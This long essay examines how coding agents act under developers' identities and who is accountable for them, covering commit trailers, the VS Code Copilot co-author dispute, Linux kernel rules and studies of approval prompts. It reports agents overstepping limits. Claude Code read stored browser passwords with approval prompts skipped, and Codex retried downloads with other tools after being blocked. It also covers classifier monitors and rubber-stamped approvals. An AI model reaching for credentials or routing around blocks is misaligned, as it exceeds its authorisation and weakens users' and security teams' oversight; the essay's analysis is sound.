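Suppose a developer starts a coding agent in a terminal on a company laptop and types one sentence asking it to fix a failing test and push the change. Without further input, the agent runs the tests, which create a temporary database in the company's cloud account. It then edits a file, runs the tests again, records the change with `git commit` and sends it to GitHub with `git push`.

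| Record | Name it shows | What could reveal the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system's process list | The developer's account | The agent's program, as the ancestor of the Git command while that command runs |
| Git's author and committer fields | The developer, in both | A trailer in the commit message, if there is one |
| Key used to push | The GitHub account that registered the key, here the developer's | Nothing, unless the agent has its own key |
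| GitHub's log of the push | The developer's GitHub account | Nothing directly, though it leads to the commit and any trailer |
| Cloud audit log | The owner of the cloud key | Weak hints, such as the timing of requests |

The process list contains the strongest evidence, but only briefly. Every process has a parent, the process that started it. The parents of a Git command run by the agent lead back to the agent's program, while those of a command the developer typed lead back only to the shell. The Git process that makes a commit lasts a fraction of a second, so an investigator can trace its parents later only if other software was recording processes at the time. Many companies install security software that does this.

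Git stores two names with each commit, the author who wrote the change and the committer who recorded it. They differ when, for example, a project's maintainer applies a patch that somebody sent by email. Git normally takes both names from the same text settings. DeployHQ's *Claude Code Git & Source Control* explains that Claude Code runs the developer's copy of Git with the developer's configuration, so both fields contain the developer's name.

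Tietze (2025) objects to this in *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software*. Tietze argues that a developer who leaves the commit to Claude Code probably wants a summary of changes that somebody else came up with, and advises, "Then be honest and let Claude Code be the author." Git can set the author of a single commit, so a developer could follow this advice and remain the committer. That would describe the example rather well, since the agent wrote the fix and the developer's account recorded it.

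Some developers also sign their commits with a cryptographic key. If Git signs automatically and the key is unlocked, the agent's commits also get valid signatures. A valid signature proves that someone or something with access to the key made the commit. If the key were on a device that needs a touch for each signature, the signature would at least show that a person was present.

GitHub doesn't require the names in a commit to match the account that pushes it. It checks that the sender holds a key registered to an account with access to the project. Git also sends the server a short text labelled "agent", which identifies the version of Git rather than the coding agent. When a coding agent pushes with the developer's key, GitHub identifies only the developer's account, so the agent is impersonating the developer in the sense defined earlier.

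The cloud audit log doesn't record the push, but it does record the creation of the test database, under the identity that owns the key. If the whole team shares one key, the log identifies neither the developer nor the agent. Cloud logs often include the requesting program's description of itself, which would usually name the cloud provider's command-line tool. If the push also triggers an automatic deployment, the log shows the deployment system's account, and an investigator has to trace the deployment back to the commit.

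The agent's software may keep a better record than any of these. According to the August 2025 version of Anthropic's *Claude Code settings*, Claude Code kept chat transcripts on the developer's computer for 30 days by default. A transcript can show both what the developer asked for and what the agent ran. But colleagues normally can't see it, and the developer or any program running under the developer's account can change or delete it.

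### What a commit trailer proves

The trailer is the only one of these clues that is copied along with the project's code. Trailers are structured lines at the end of a commit message that programs can read. GitHub recognises the "Co-authored-by" trailer and displays the co-author on the commit. *VS Code Copilot Co-Author*, the security company Penligent's account of the dispute described below, notes that human co-authors usually share responsibility for the work, as they do in pair programming.

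Anthropic and OpenAI both use the "Co-authored-by" trailer for their agents. By default, Claude Code adds a line that names the Claude model, as DeployHQ describes, and Anthropic lets developers change the wording. *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex adds "Co-authored-by: Codex" unless the developer sets different text or an empty value. Developers don't usually list a compiler as a co-author. In this respect, treating the agent as a partner makes it more visible, which counts against the claim that the framing hides it.

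Developers can easily remove the credit line, however. VelvetShark, a website that explains how, says "your commits will be 100% yours again". Only the label would change, since the agent would do the same work with the same rights. The site also warns that the newest form of the setting needs a recent version of Claude Code, because older versions reject it and ignore the whole settings file. That file can also contain the developer's rules about which commands the agent may run, so someone who only wanted to remove the credit line could also switch off those rules.

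A commit trailer is plain text that anyone can type. Penligent gives the example of a company that requires a senior engineer to review every commit with a Copilot trailer. A developer who wants to avoid the review can delete the line before pushing, and somebody else can add it to code written without AI. Git computes each commit's identifier partly from its message, so changing the trailer after colleagues have copied the commit produces a different identifier, which they can notice. A trailer is therefore good evidence of what the message contained when the developer pushed it, but much weaker evidence of who wrote the code.

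A missing trailer is even weaker evidence, partly because products add the line under different conditions. Claude Code labels the commits that Claude makes. VS Code has a setting that labels any commit made inside the editor that contains code the editor attributes to AI, regardless of who makes the commit. If the agent in the example had fixed the test and the developer had then run `git commit` in an ordinary terminal, neither product would have added a label.

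VelvetShark says that Claude Code also adds a session link to commits and pull requests it makes from the cloud or from a session that the developer controls remotely. The link could be much more useful than a name to someone with access to the session, because it leads to a record of the work. Developers can turn off the link too.

### VS Code's Copilot trailer in spring 2026

VS Code added a setting called `git.addAICoAuthor` in version 1.110, the February 2026 release. The default was "off", which adds nothing to the commit message. The value "chatAndAgent" adds "Co-authored-by: Copilot" when Copilot's chat or agent produced some of the code, and "all" also counts the inline suggestions that Copilot has offered since 2021.

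A Microsoft product manager proposed changing the default to "all" in pull request 310226, which Arthur, in *VS Code Now Credits Copilot on Every Commit by Default*, dates to 15 April. Dmitriy Vasyura, a VS Code engineer, merged it the next day. There was no release note or message to users, according to Rudra (2026), in *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot*. VS Code added the line crediting Copilot after the developer had finished the commit message, so the developer couldn't see and remove it before committing. One developer replaced a Copilot-generated message with a handwritten one and still found Copilot listed as co-author of the commit.

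Users then complained that Copilot was getting credit for work it hadn't done, though not all of their reports were accurate. The user who started the discussion *VS Code v1.117.0 automatically adds GitHub Copilot as your co author*, adithyassekhar, first wrote "I don't even use copilot", and later worked out that accepting an inline suggestion, such as a typo fix in a list of changes, had been enough to add the co-author trailer. But other users reported the trailer even though they had turned off VS Code's AI features, and Vasyura accepted that the setting shouldn't have been active for them or have credited AI with changes it hadn't made.

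Press accounts disagree about when the default changed, but the pull requests resolve most of the disagreement. TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow* dates the change to March, when the setting had only just reached users and was still off. The default changed to "all" on 16 April. On 27 April the team merged pull request 312880, which narrowed it to "chatAndAgent", and on 3 May merged 313931, which returned it to "off". Some accounts leave out the change to "chatAndAgent".

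The version numbers fit this order. VS Code had moved to weekly releases, with versions 1.116 to 1.119 coming out in April and early May (GitHub, 2026), so a small change could reach users within days. Users of 1.117 reported trailers after inline suggestions, which only the broadest setting, "all", would add. When heise online's *WTF* tested 1.118, the default was already "chatAndAgent". Version 1.119 returned the default to "off". The "all" default therefore seems to have reached users in 1.117 and to have been gone by 1.118, although commits from that period keep their trailers unless somebody rewrites the project's history.

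Pull request 313931 also stopped VS Code from tracking AI contributions when the developer has turned AI features off. Rudra reports that it corrected the false credits too, but the changes Penligent lists apply only when AI features are off. It is therefore less certain that VS Code now always distinguishes handwritten code from Copilot's.

According to Penligent, Copilot's automatic code review of pull request 310226 pointed out that the new default appeared in one file while another still fell back to "off", and the team fixed the mismatch before merging. The review did not address whether the trailer should be on by default. Many accounts, including sk's *Microsoft Apologizes for Enabling AI Co-Author by Default in VS Code*, wrongly present the comment as a warning about the change that Microsoft ignored.

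In his apology, Vasyura said the team had wanted to support "functionality that some customers expect" for AI-generated code, and that many similar tools did the same. On this understanding, the trailer is meant to disclose AI use, which companies have good reasons to want. Penligent mentions security teams that need to find out, after an incident, which commits contained AI-generated code and whether a person reviewed it.

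Many developers read the same line as a claim to authorship. One commenter in the discussion that adithyassekhar started wrote "That is not coauthorship" after autocomplete changed a single variable name, and added that by the same logic every program that reformats code should list itself. This is the tool view, under which autocomplete earns no credit as an author. A contributor to the FreeBSD forum thread *VS Code inserting 'Co-Authored-by Copilot' into commits regardless of usage* worried about the word "authored" and asked whether developers could still license software as their own if Copilot appeared as its co-author.

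According to sk, other developers thought the trailer could cause trouble in legal audits, because purely AI-generated material often doesn't qualify for copyright. The trailer can't change who wrote the code, but an auditor could treat it as evidence. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports a developer's fear that a false trailer would make it look as if they had used an AI tool their company had not approved. The developer would then have to explain something that neither they nor an agent had done.

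Some critics also saw the change as a marketing stunt to inflate figures for AI use. Vasyura denied any ill intent, and the public record neither proves nor disproves a commercial motive. Microsoft did gain visibility from the line, but it quickly narrowed and withdrew the default, which is at least as consistent with poor testing.

Much of the dispute comes from using one phrase for several kinds of help. Penligent suggests "AI-assisted-by" for suggestions within work that a person wrote, "Generated-by" for a large piece of code from a tool, and "Reviewed-by" for the human who checked it. It would reserve "Co-authored-by" for cases where an organisation deliberately treats the AI tool as an author. These labels would address the complaint about the variable name, but they would still be plain text, and none records whose account made the push. Penligent therefore also suggests that each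 commit include an internal reference to a log of the prompts, approvals and commands behind it.

### What security software recorded

Security software on company laptops can preserve evidence that the process list shows only briefly. It watches programs for behaviour typical of attackers and either blocks it or silently records it. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) analysed a week of these records from Sophos customers' Windows computers in June 2026. It looked at rules set off by programs running "downstream" of a coding agent, meaning the agent started them directly or through other programs, as in the traced push.

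Of the blocked activity, 56.2 percent involved access to credentials and 28.8 percent involved running code the way attackers do. Sophos counted the machines affected, so an agent that repeatedly retried a blocked command on one machine didn't inflate the figures. Of the activity matched by the silent rules, 38.5 percent resembled attempts to hide from detection and 34.0 percent resembled the network activity of malware contacting its controller.

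One rule, which detects programs that use a Windows service to decrypt the browser's stored credentials, accounted for 42.6 percent of the blocked credential activity. In one example, GStack, an add-on for coding agents, was running under Claude Code and asked Windows to decrypt browser data for the current user. Windows ties this kind of encryption to the user's account, so a program running as the developer can request decryption whether or not the developer wanted it. Sophos thinks the add-on was almost certainly just automating a browser session, but that blocking it was correct.

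In another case, Codex tried to download the official Python installer. It first used certutil, a Windows program for managing certificates that attackers often use for downloads, and the security software blocked it. Codex tried a variation one second later and more about ten minutes after that, then switched to bitsadmin, another Windows tool, which the software also blocked. Sophos points out that changing methods after a block used to help distinguish a live attacker from a simple script, but benign agents now do it too.

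These examples show that the process record can reveal an agent that Git and GitHub would miss, but it gives less evidence of what the developer asked for. Sophos found that Claude Code had closed a browser and started a script named `decrypt_wp_pass.py`, which read the browser's stored credentials. A separate command listed credentials saved in Windows. The agent was running with a flag that skips its approval prompts. The developer may have asked for help recovering a lost password, or may have had no idea that the agent would look there. Sophos also could not confirm why Cursor tried to add a script to the folder of programs that run at startup.

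The data cover one week, one operating system and one company's customers, and Sophos calls them a "first-pass, short signal dump". Sophos published percentages of alerts, but not how many machines produced them or how many ran agents without triggering any. The data therefore can't be used to estimate how often a company should expect an alert, or whether agents cause more of them than developers do. Sophos also sells the software, so it benefits from concluding that the existing protections work as designed, though it admits that one old rule needed changes to reduce false alarms.

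Vaughan (2026), in *When Your Agent Looks Like an Attacker*, dates the Sophos analysis to 7 July and concludes that agents "routinely" trigger rules meant for malware. Sophos is more careful, saying the shift "is not large yet". Its casework gives some sense of the burden on investigators. Sophos reviewed 86 cases tagged as AI in the twelve months to the end of June 2026 and found that 34 involved attackers using AI, 25 were harmless developer tools, and 27 only contained an AI keyword. These counts don't show how common agents are among all its cases, and Sophos (2026) notes elsewhere that telemetry from many incidents contains no sign of the AI help that attackers may have had.

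Companies now have to decide whether to take an alert less seriously when an agent caused it. The Hacker News suggests relaxing the rules about downloads and unusual commands for processes that descend from `claude.exe` or `cursor.exe`, or that work in the agent's own folders. This treats the agent as a separate actor on the laptop, even though it has no account of its own. But a hijacked agent following instructions an attacker planted in a file has the same parent process as one working as intended. The Hacker News advises companies to keep enforcing credential rules for agents, and says an agent shouldn't get blanket access to stored credentials just because it runs under a trusted user's account.

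## Whom do contracts, project rules and developers hold responsible?

Most records of an agent's work lead back to the developer's account, so a colleague knows whom to ask first. But who is responsible for the work depends on contracts, project rules and professional habit.

### What vendors accept

Vendors' terms have mostly left customers responsible for the results of an agent's work. GitHub told users of the 2021 preview that they used Copilot's suggestions at their own risk. In 2025, under its terms for the paid product, customers kept all responsibility for their code, including any suggestions they put into it. That wording suits a program that suggests code, but it fits poorly when an agent deletes a folder, because nobody chose to include the deletion in a project.

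On its 2025 security page for Claude Code, Anthropic told users that the program had only the permissions they granted, and that they were responsible for checking proposed code and commands before approving them. This duty is reasonable when somebody has read the command, but it is harder to apply in modes that vendors themselves provide, where commands run without the user's approval of each one.

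Vendors do accept some liability, most clearly for copyright. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers of its Copilot products, including GitHub Copilot, against copyright suits over the output, provided they kept its filters on. OpenAI and Anthropic made similar promises to business customers later that year. None of these promises would help a company whose agent had wiped a database. For individual users outside Europe, OpenAI's terms of December 2024 capped its total liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid for the service in the past twelve months, whichever was greater, so someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240. Vendors revise their terms often, and large companies can negotiate their own.

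The European Union's revised product-liability directive, adopted in 2024, bars makers from using contracts to exclude their liability for defective products, though it does little for professional users. It treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence, but must still show that the product was defective and caused the damage.

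Only individuals can claim under the directive, however, and it does not cover data used for work or property used exclusively for work. A company that loses its customer database to an agent has no claim under it, and neither does a freelancer who loses a client's files. The freelancer might have a claim if the agent deleted family photos from their laptop. That leaves contracts and the ordinary law of negligence to cover the damage that coding agents are most likely to do.

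### Who may sign for a patch to the Linux kernel

Open-source projects accept code from people they don't employ, so they need rules about who vouches for it. The Linux kernel has had such a rule for many years. Every patch, or proposed change, carries a "Signed-off-by" line with the contributor's name. By adding this line, the contributor certifies under the Developer Certificate of Origin that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence.

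The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding a sign-off line because "only humans can legally certify" the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check that it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take "full responsibility for the contribution". Taking full responsibility goes further than signing off, because the certificate covers the origin of the code and doesn't promise that it works.

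The policy came out of the kernel's 2025 Maintainers Summit, where the developer Sasha Levin pushed for a written consensus. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the maintainers insisted on human accountability and did not want purely machine-generated submissions. Levin promised to write something down but did not commit to enforcing it.

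The rule would be hard to enforce because an agent running under a developer's account can produce a sign-off that looks exactly like the developer's own. A sign-off is plain text, and Git adds one if the command includes the option `-s`, taking the name from the same settings that supply the committer's name. The rule therefore depends on the agent following instructions and on the developer being honest when it doesn't.

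The kernel's rules also give instructions to the assistant. An assistant used to find bugs must try to reproduce each non-trivial bug, write and test a fix, and state what it could not build or verify. It then leaves the result for the developer to review and "must never send anything itself". The stated reason is that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports. In the project-management terms that Ververs and colleagues use, the assistant can be responsible for much of the work while the person who sends it stays accountable.

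Each maintainer who passes a patch on also signs off on it, so a change that reaches the main kernel usually has several names on it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* require contributors to understand and be able to defend everything they submit. A maintainer may reject generated work outright, ask for extra testing or put it at the back of the queue. Maintainers are therefore responsible for accepting a patch, in addition to the submitter's responsibility for sending it.

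Other projects have different rules. Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026) reports that NetBSD, another operating system, bans AI-generated code, while the graphics project Mesa requires contributors to understand the generated code they submit. LWN, a Linux news site, reports that members of Debian, which distributes a complete Linux system, have considered a draft resolution making contributors accountable for AI-assisted work, including "vouching for the technical merit, security, license compliance, and utility" of it. All of these rules either exclude the agent's work or make a person responsible for it. None gives the vendor a role, which isn't surprising, since a volunteer project has no authority over vendors.

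### Should the patch name the tool?

The kernel project also asked developers to record which agent had helped, using the label "Assisted-by" followed by the name of the AI tool and the model version. This label did not suggest authorship, unlike the Copilot co-author credit that annoyed VS Code users. Developers were not supposed to list basic tools such as compilers and editors, so the rule treated AI as more than a basic tool but less than a colleague.

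By the summer, several kernel developers had turned against the requirement for LLM attribution. On 2 July 2026 Jeff Layton proposed removing it, arguing that not everyone followed it, that it gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody had explained what the information was for. In his reply, *Re: [PATCH] Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, Laurent Pinchart (2026) pointed out that a separate document would still ask contributors to disclose their tools.

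Christian Brauner suggested shortening the label to "Assisted-by: LLM". Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* circulated that proposal and mentioned that at least one maintainer was already removing the labels from patches before accepting them. Another developer, Konstantin Ryabitsev, had instructed his agent to add what it had been used for, such as design, code or tests, which would have told a reviewer more than a model's name does.

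The maintainers agreed at their next summit, in Prague on 8 October, to drop the label. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the latest development cycle carried it, or about 10 percent. One maintainer guessed that around 90 percent of contributors now use language models. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a contributor may use a model for only some patches, but few people at the summit thought most AI-assisted work was being labelled. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others kept quiet because they feared a backlash.

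Pinchart objected that a policy tells people what the project expects even if some of them cheat. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, replied that by the same logic the project should forbid compilers, because anyone who can't write the kernel in assembly language doesn't understand the machine. His own, simpler requirement was that people "understand what they are doing."

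In mid-October, Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* reported that the project had not yet merged the change. The published rules for AI assistants no longer mention the label, but the guidelines on generated content still ask contributors to name their tools in the text accompanying a patch and to include their prompts if a few prompts produced most of the code.

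Torvalds's test is harder to apply than it sounds. That same week, according to Linux Stans, he published kernel code that Claude Code had written, tested and reviewed under his direction, and he said so in the description. He also used a language model to make sense of a bug in code that he found too obscure to follow. A separate test program confirmed the bug, but when language models supply both the code and the explanation of it, a contributor can sincerely believe they understand a change and be wrong. Reviewers have started to use language models too. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) describes kernel developers running several models on each patch to filter out invented problems.

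The episode fits the earlier point that treating an agent as a partner can make it more visible. The kernel lost its label mainly because of low compliance, but the argument that the loss didn't matter came from the tool view, in Torvalds's comparison with a compiler.

### The case for developer ownership

The four early adopters whom Ververs and colleagues studied all hold the developer responsible for the agent's code, as the kernel's maintainers do. Armin Ronacher thinks the developer owns the code whatever wrote it, and he keeps some work away from the agent because he knows he couldn't sign off on the result. Willison thinks a developer's job is to deliver code they have proven to work. Mitchell Hashimoto makes the final judgment himself before anything ships. Peter Steinberger looks after the overall design and checks selected parts. His position is the most demanding in one respect,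 because he accepts responsibility for code he may not have read.

To see whether other developers agreed, Ververs and colleagues ran a survey between 4 August and 15 September 2026, recruiting people through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups. Of the 413 people who answered at least one question, they kept 242, after removing those who skipped too many questions, gave the same answer throughout or failed an attention check. They classed 171 of the 242 (71 percent) as users of coding agents. The sample is not representative of any particular population. Of those who named a country, 63 percent worked in Germany, although respondents there and elsewhere gave similar answers on how to divide the work.

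Users and non-users of agents overwhelmingly agreed that developers should be held accountable for an agent's mistakes. Most agent users also accepted that a mistake in generated code can be the agent's error, the human's or both. They were distinguishing who caused a mistake from who is accountable for it, much as Porter and colleagues recommend. The questions about accountability came after those about dividing the work, so that they would not lead people to assign themselves more of it.

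The strongest argument for holding developers responsible is that somebody has to be able to answer for the code. When a kernel maintainer asks why a patch takes a particular lock, the submitter can explain the choice, or fix or withdraw the patch. If "the agent wrote that" were an acceptable reply, the maintainer would have nobody to question, and careless contributors would use it most. The developer also chose the task and the tool, knows which files matter, and benefits when the work goes well. A vendor serving millions of projects knows none of this about any particular one. Developers already answer for code they copy from a website or import from a library, and it would be odd if generated code were the only kind they could disown.

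Ververs and colleagues write that "agents are tools" which follow the developer's prompt, and they consider the notion of AI autonomy a dead end. They also admit that agents are complex systems whose behaviour is hard to predict, and conclude that the real problem is whether the agent has understood the prompt and whether the developer understands the resulting code. On this account, a developer who gets a bad result should look first at their own instructions and checks.

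Developers' practice doesn't quite match the principle. Among agent users, 86 percent wanted the final judgment that a change is ready to ship to rest mainly or entirely with a human. But when asked who should review a change for gaps and risks, 36 percent chose mainly or only the human, 36 percent mainly or only the agent, and the rest an equal split. Over a third of users said that for many tasks they trusted their AI tools more than themselves. One respondent found reading the agent's code so repetitive that "I just sign a contract where the machine says it works". That developer still has to answer for the code but can say little about it.

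### Whom companies hold accountable

Agreement is much weaker inside large companies. 1Password, which sells password and credential management, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American firms in late May and early June 2026. When it asked who is held accountable if an agent causes harm, the answers were spread across the organisation. Five percent named the agent itself, and 65 percent thought a different person should be responsible, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*.

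These results are more compatible with those of Ververs and colleagues than they seem. Ververs and colleagues asked whether developers should answer for an agent's mistakes, and someone can agree while thinking that others should answer too. 1Password asked who does answer in practice, and its question covered agents in general, including some that run in production with no developer watching. A person might firmly believe that developers should own their code and still not know who in the company would have to explain why an agent read the personnel files.

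The survey suggests why that might be unclear. Of its respondents, 71 percent said agents at their company could reach sensitive information, and at about four in ten organisations agents reached data nobody had approved them to access. Forty percent of developers gave agents lasting access to systems and secrets. One network administrator described an outage that took a long time to trace because an agent had been using an expired credential and the company kept almost no logs for accounts that don't belong to people. 1Password has an interest in these findings because it is building a service that ties each credential to a particular agent and the person who authorised it.

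Jason Meller, a vice-president at the company, holds whoever authorised the agent's access accountable, "regardless of who was typing the prompts". This is a good rule for a deployed agent with its own credentials, because somebody decided to issue them and can explain why. It works less well on a developer's laptop, where the agent can reach whatever the developer's account can. If an administrator gives a developer the key to the live database and the developer then starts an agent to fix a test, the agent has the key too, though nobody may have decided that it should.

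### Does it follow that the developer alone should answer?

Holding an agent accountable achieves nothing, but that alone doesn't make the developer responsible for everything the agent does. The developer would also have to be the only person whose choices shaped the result, and on a company laptop this is often false.

Suppose an agent finds a live password and wipes the wrong database. The developer chose the task and perhaps the mode that skips approval prompts. The employer decided that an ordinary laptop could reach the live system, and may have required the agent and set the deadline. Some of the survey's respondents mention pressure from managers or colleagues, and one wanted to work alone without "being judged for working slower than with an agent". The vendor decided how much the agent could read by default and whether the sandbox was on. In VS Code, as described earlier, the vendor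 also made sessions in a separate worktree run without confirmation.

Calling the agent a tool doesn't remove the vendor from this list. People who buy a drill expect its maker to answer for it if it catches fire, and the European directive covers software makers by treating software as a product. If Torvalds's compiler translates a program wrongly, the developer can point to the published rules of the language, and the compiler's makers will usually accept that they have a bug to fix. No such rules specify what an agent will do with a sentence in English, so the developer has fewer grounds for complaint and is less able to predict the result. That is a poor reason to give the developer a larger share of the responsibility.

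Defenders of sole ownership can reply that sharing responsibility weakens it, because each party will blame the others. This happens often enough to take seriously. The kernel project avoids it by holding submitters responsible for what they send and maintainers for what they accept. A company could divide responsibility for the wiped database in the same way. The developer would explain the instruction and the mode to the team lead, whoever manages the live system would explain why the password worked from a laptop, and the vendor would explain its default settings to its customers. Blaming another party would not excuse any of them from answering for their own part.

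The kernel's rule also covers work that people can review before it takes effect, which is often not true of a coding agent's actions. A patch does nothing until someone applies it, so the submitter can take a week to read it and a maintainer can still refuse it. A command that deletes a database takes effect at once, and the developer may see it only afterwards. It is fair to hold a submitter fully responsible for a patch, but less fair to hold a developer fully responsible for a command unless they had a real chance to stop it, and approval prompts may not always provide one.

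A developer's share of the responsibility should therefore depend on how much they controlled. A freelancer who picks the agent, owns the laptop, reads the vendor's warnings and switches off the prompts anyway has made nearly all the relevant choices, so it is about right to hold them solely responsible. An employee who uses the agent the company requires, with settings the company and the vendor chose, should still have to explain what they asked for and what they checked, but not why the settings allowed everything else the agent did.

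## Can a developer supervise what an agent does in their name?

An approval prompt in a coding agent lets a person decide whether the model's proposal goes ahead. The harness holds the model's request, such as a terminal command, and shows it to the developer, who can allow or refuse it. The accept key played roughly the same role for Copilot's grey suggestions in 2021.

The view that developers are responsible for whatever their agents do depends heavily on permission prompts. If a developer read a command and allowed it, a team lead can fairly ask why. If the developer approved it without reading it, or no prompt appeared, the responsibility has to come from an earlier decision, such as starting the agent or giving it an access key.

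To decide properly whether to approve a command, the developer has to work out what it will do, see whether it belongs to the task and be willing to refuse it. Prompts often give little help with the first step. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. Prompts for file edits are more useful because they can show the lines that would change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and counted 31 in which the prompt gave the user too little information. For instance, a prompt to run a script may show only the script's name, and approving it allows whatever the script contains.

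### What Anthropic measured

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode a second model, called a classifier, replaces the developer in checking the riskier actions. Anthropic defended the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) with figures on how people answer permission prompts.

Users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. That doesn't prove they were careless, since most prompts concern safe, routine commands. But they rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented, which describe what it intends to do before it starts. Anthropic interprets this difference to mean that people think about plans and click through commands. Part of the gap must have another cause, because a plan is an early draft that invites changes, and rejecting one takes the developer very little effort.

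A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips approval prompts, and 49.5 percent of active terminal users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without one. Anthropic considers many of these rules equivalent to allowing any command.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused. About 17 percent refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

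Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent, and did as well late in a session as early on. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped 6 that it had let through. Neither would have stopped the remaining 110.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where none of their own files were at risk, so they may have approved commands they would refuse on their own computers. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. The decline during sessions is harder to attribute to the setting, since early and late prompts came from the same environment, although people probably tire of somebody else's code sooner than their own. The commands were also designed to be clearly dangerous, which may have made them easier to classify.

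Anthropic studied Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

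These percentages describe flagged sessions, so they don't show how often agents cause harm overall. Users also had to opt in to auto mode at the time, and those who did may have had safer tasks or better-configured projects. The comparison somewhat supports Anthropic's claim that auto mode does no worse than a typical user, but it can't show that the classifier caused the difference.

Anthropic has an interest in these results because it wants customers to leave its agents running for longer. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's post of the same name, Willison (2026) "absolutely" accepts that the classifier is better than constant questions. But Willison also points to the 11 percent of dangerous commands it missed, and wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

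### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Many developers also say in surveys that they approve actions without much attention, though the figures are less dramatic. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed them and 20.6 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading everything would defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

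People probably overstate their care in surveys, so the true figures may be worse. But three-quarters of the same respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and most said they were more careful when a request surprised them.

Many developers who review an agent's code carefully still approve some of its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 users of coding agents about both habits. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Careful code review can't make up for this, because a command that deletes data or a request that reads a password may leave no trace in the code.

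Developers who knew of the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security incident or bad practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions without close review.

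People can do better when prompts are clear and few. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount. The 34 people who had to approve or refuse every action refused about 60 percent of those that went beyond the user's request, compared with 13.6 percent in Anthropic's test.

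The two studies differ in too many ways to say why. Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts, about everyday decisions such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. But these actions were much milder than Anthropic's dangerous commands, so one might have expected people to approve more of them. They still approved 40 percent. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since 30 of the 34 allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome.

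Yan let another group write rules in advance to allow, ask about or forbid whole categories of action. The group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. Even with these rules, they blocked only about 40 percent of the excess actions.

Developers can supervise closely in favourable conditions. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed 19 Microsoft employees using the agent in Cursor to fix problems in projects they already knew. The developers followed the agent's work live after 84 percent of their instructions. They inspected the changed lines after 67 percent of the responses that altered code, and rejected changes after 10 percent. They needed to watch because the agent made changes after 38 percent of the instructions that hadn't asked for any code changes.

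Most of these developers were new to such agents, and each worked with one agent for about an hour while a researcher watched. Most people would be attentive under those conditions. The sessions took place in early 2025, and agents now work unattended for much longer.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers of agents' pull requests on GitHub through 11,429 reviews. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 percent fewer comments on individual lines, while their approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell. The study attributes the rise to the reviewers' experience rather than the passage of time, though better agents could explain part of it. Pull requests wait until somebody accepts them, so even reviewers with time to think seem to become less careful.

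Developers also supervise in other ways. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and sometimes treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. For them, watching partly replaces approving. Watching works when an agent is slowly heading in the wrong direction, but not when a single command deletes a database in a second.

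### Authorising a task and authorising its steps

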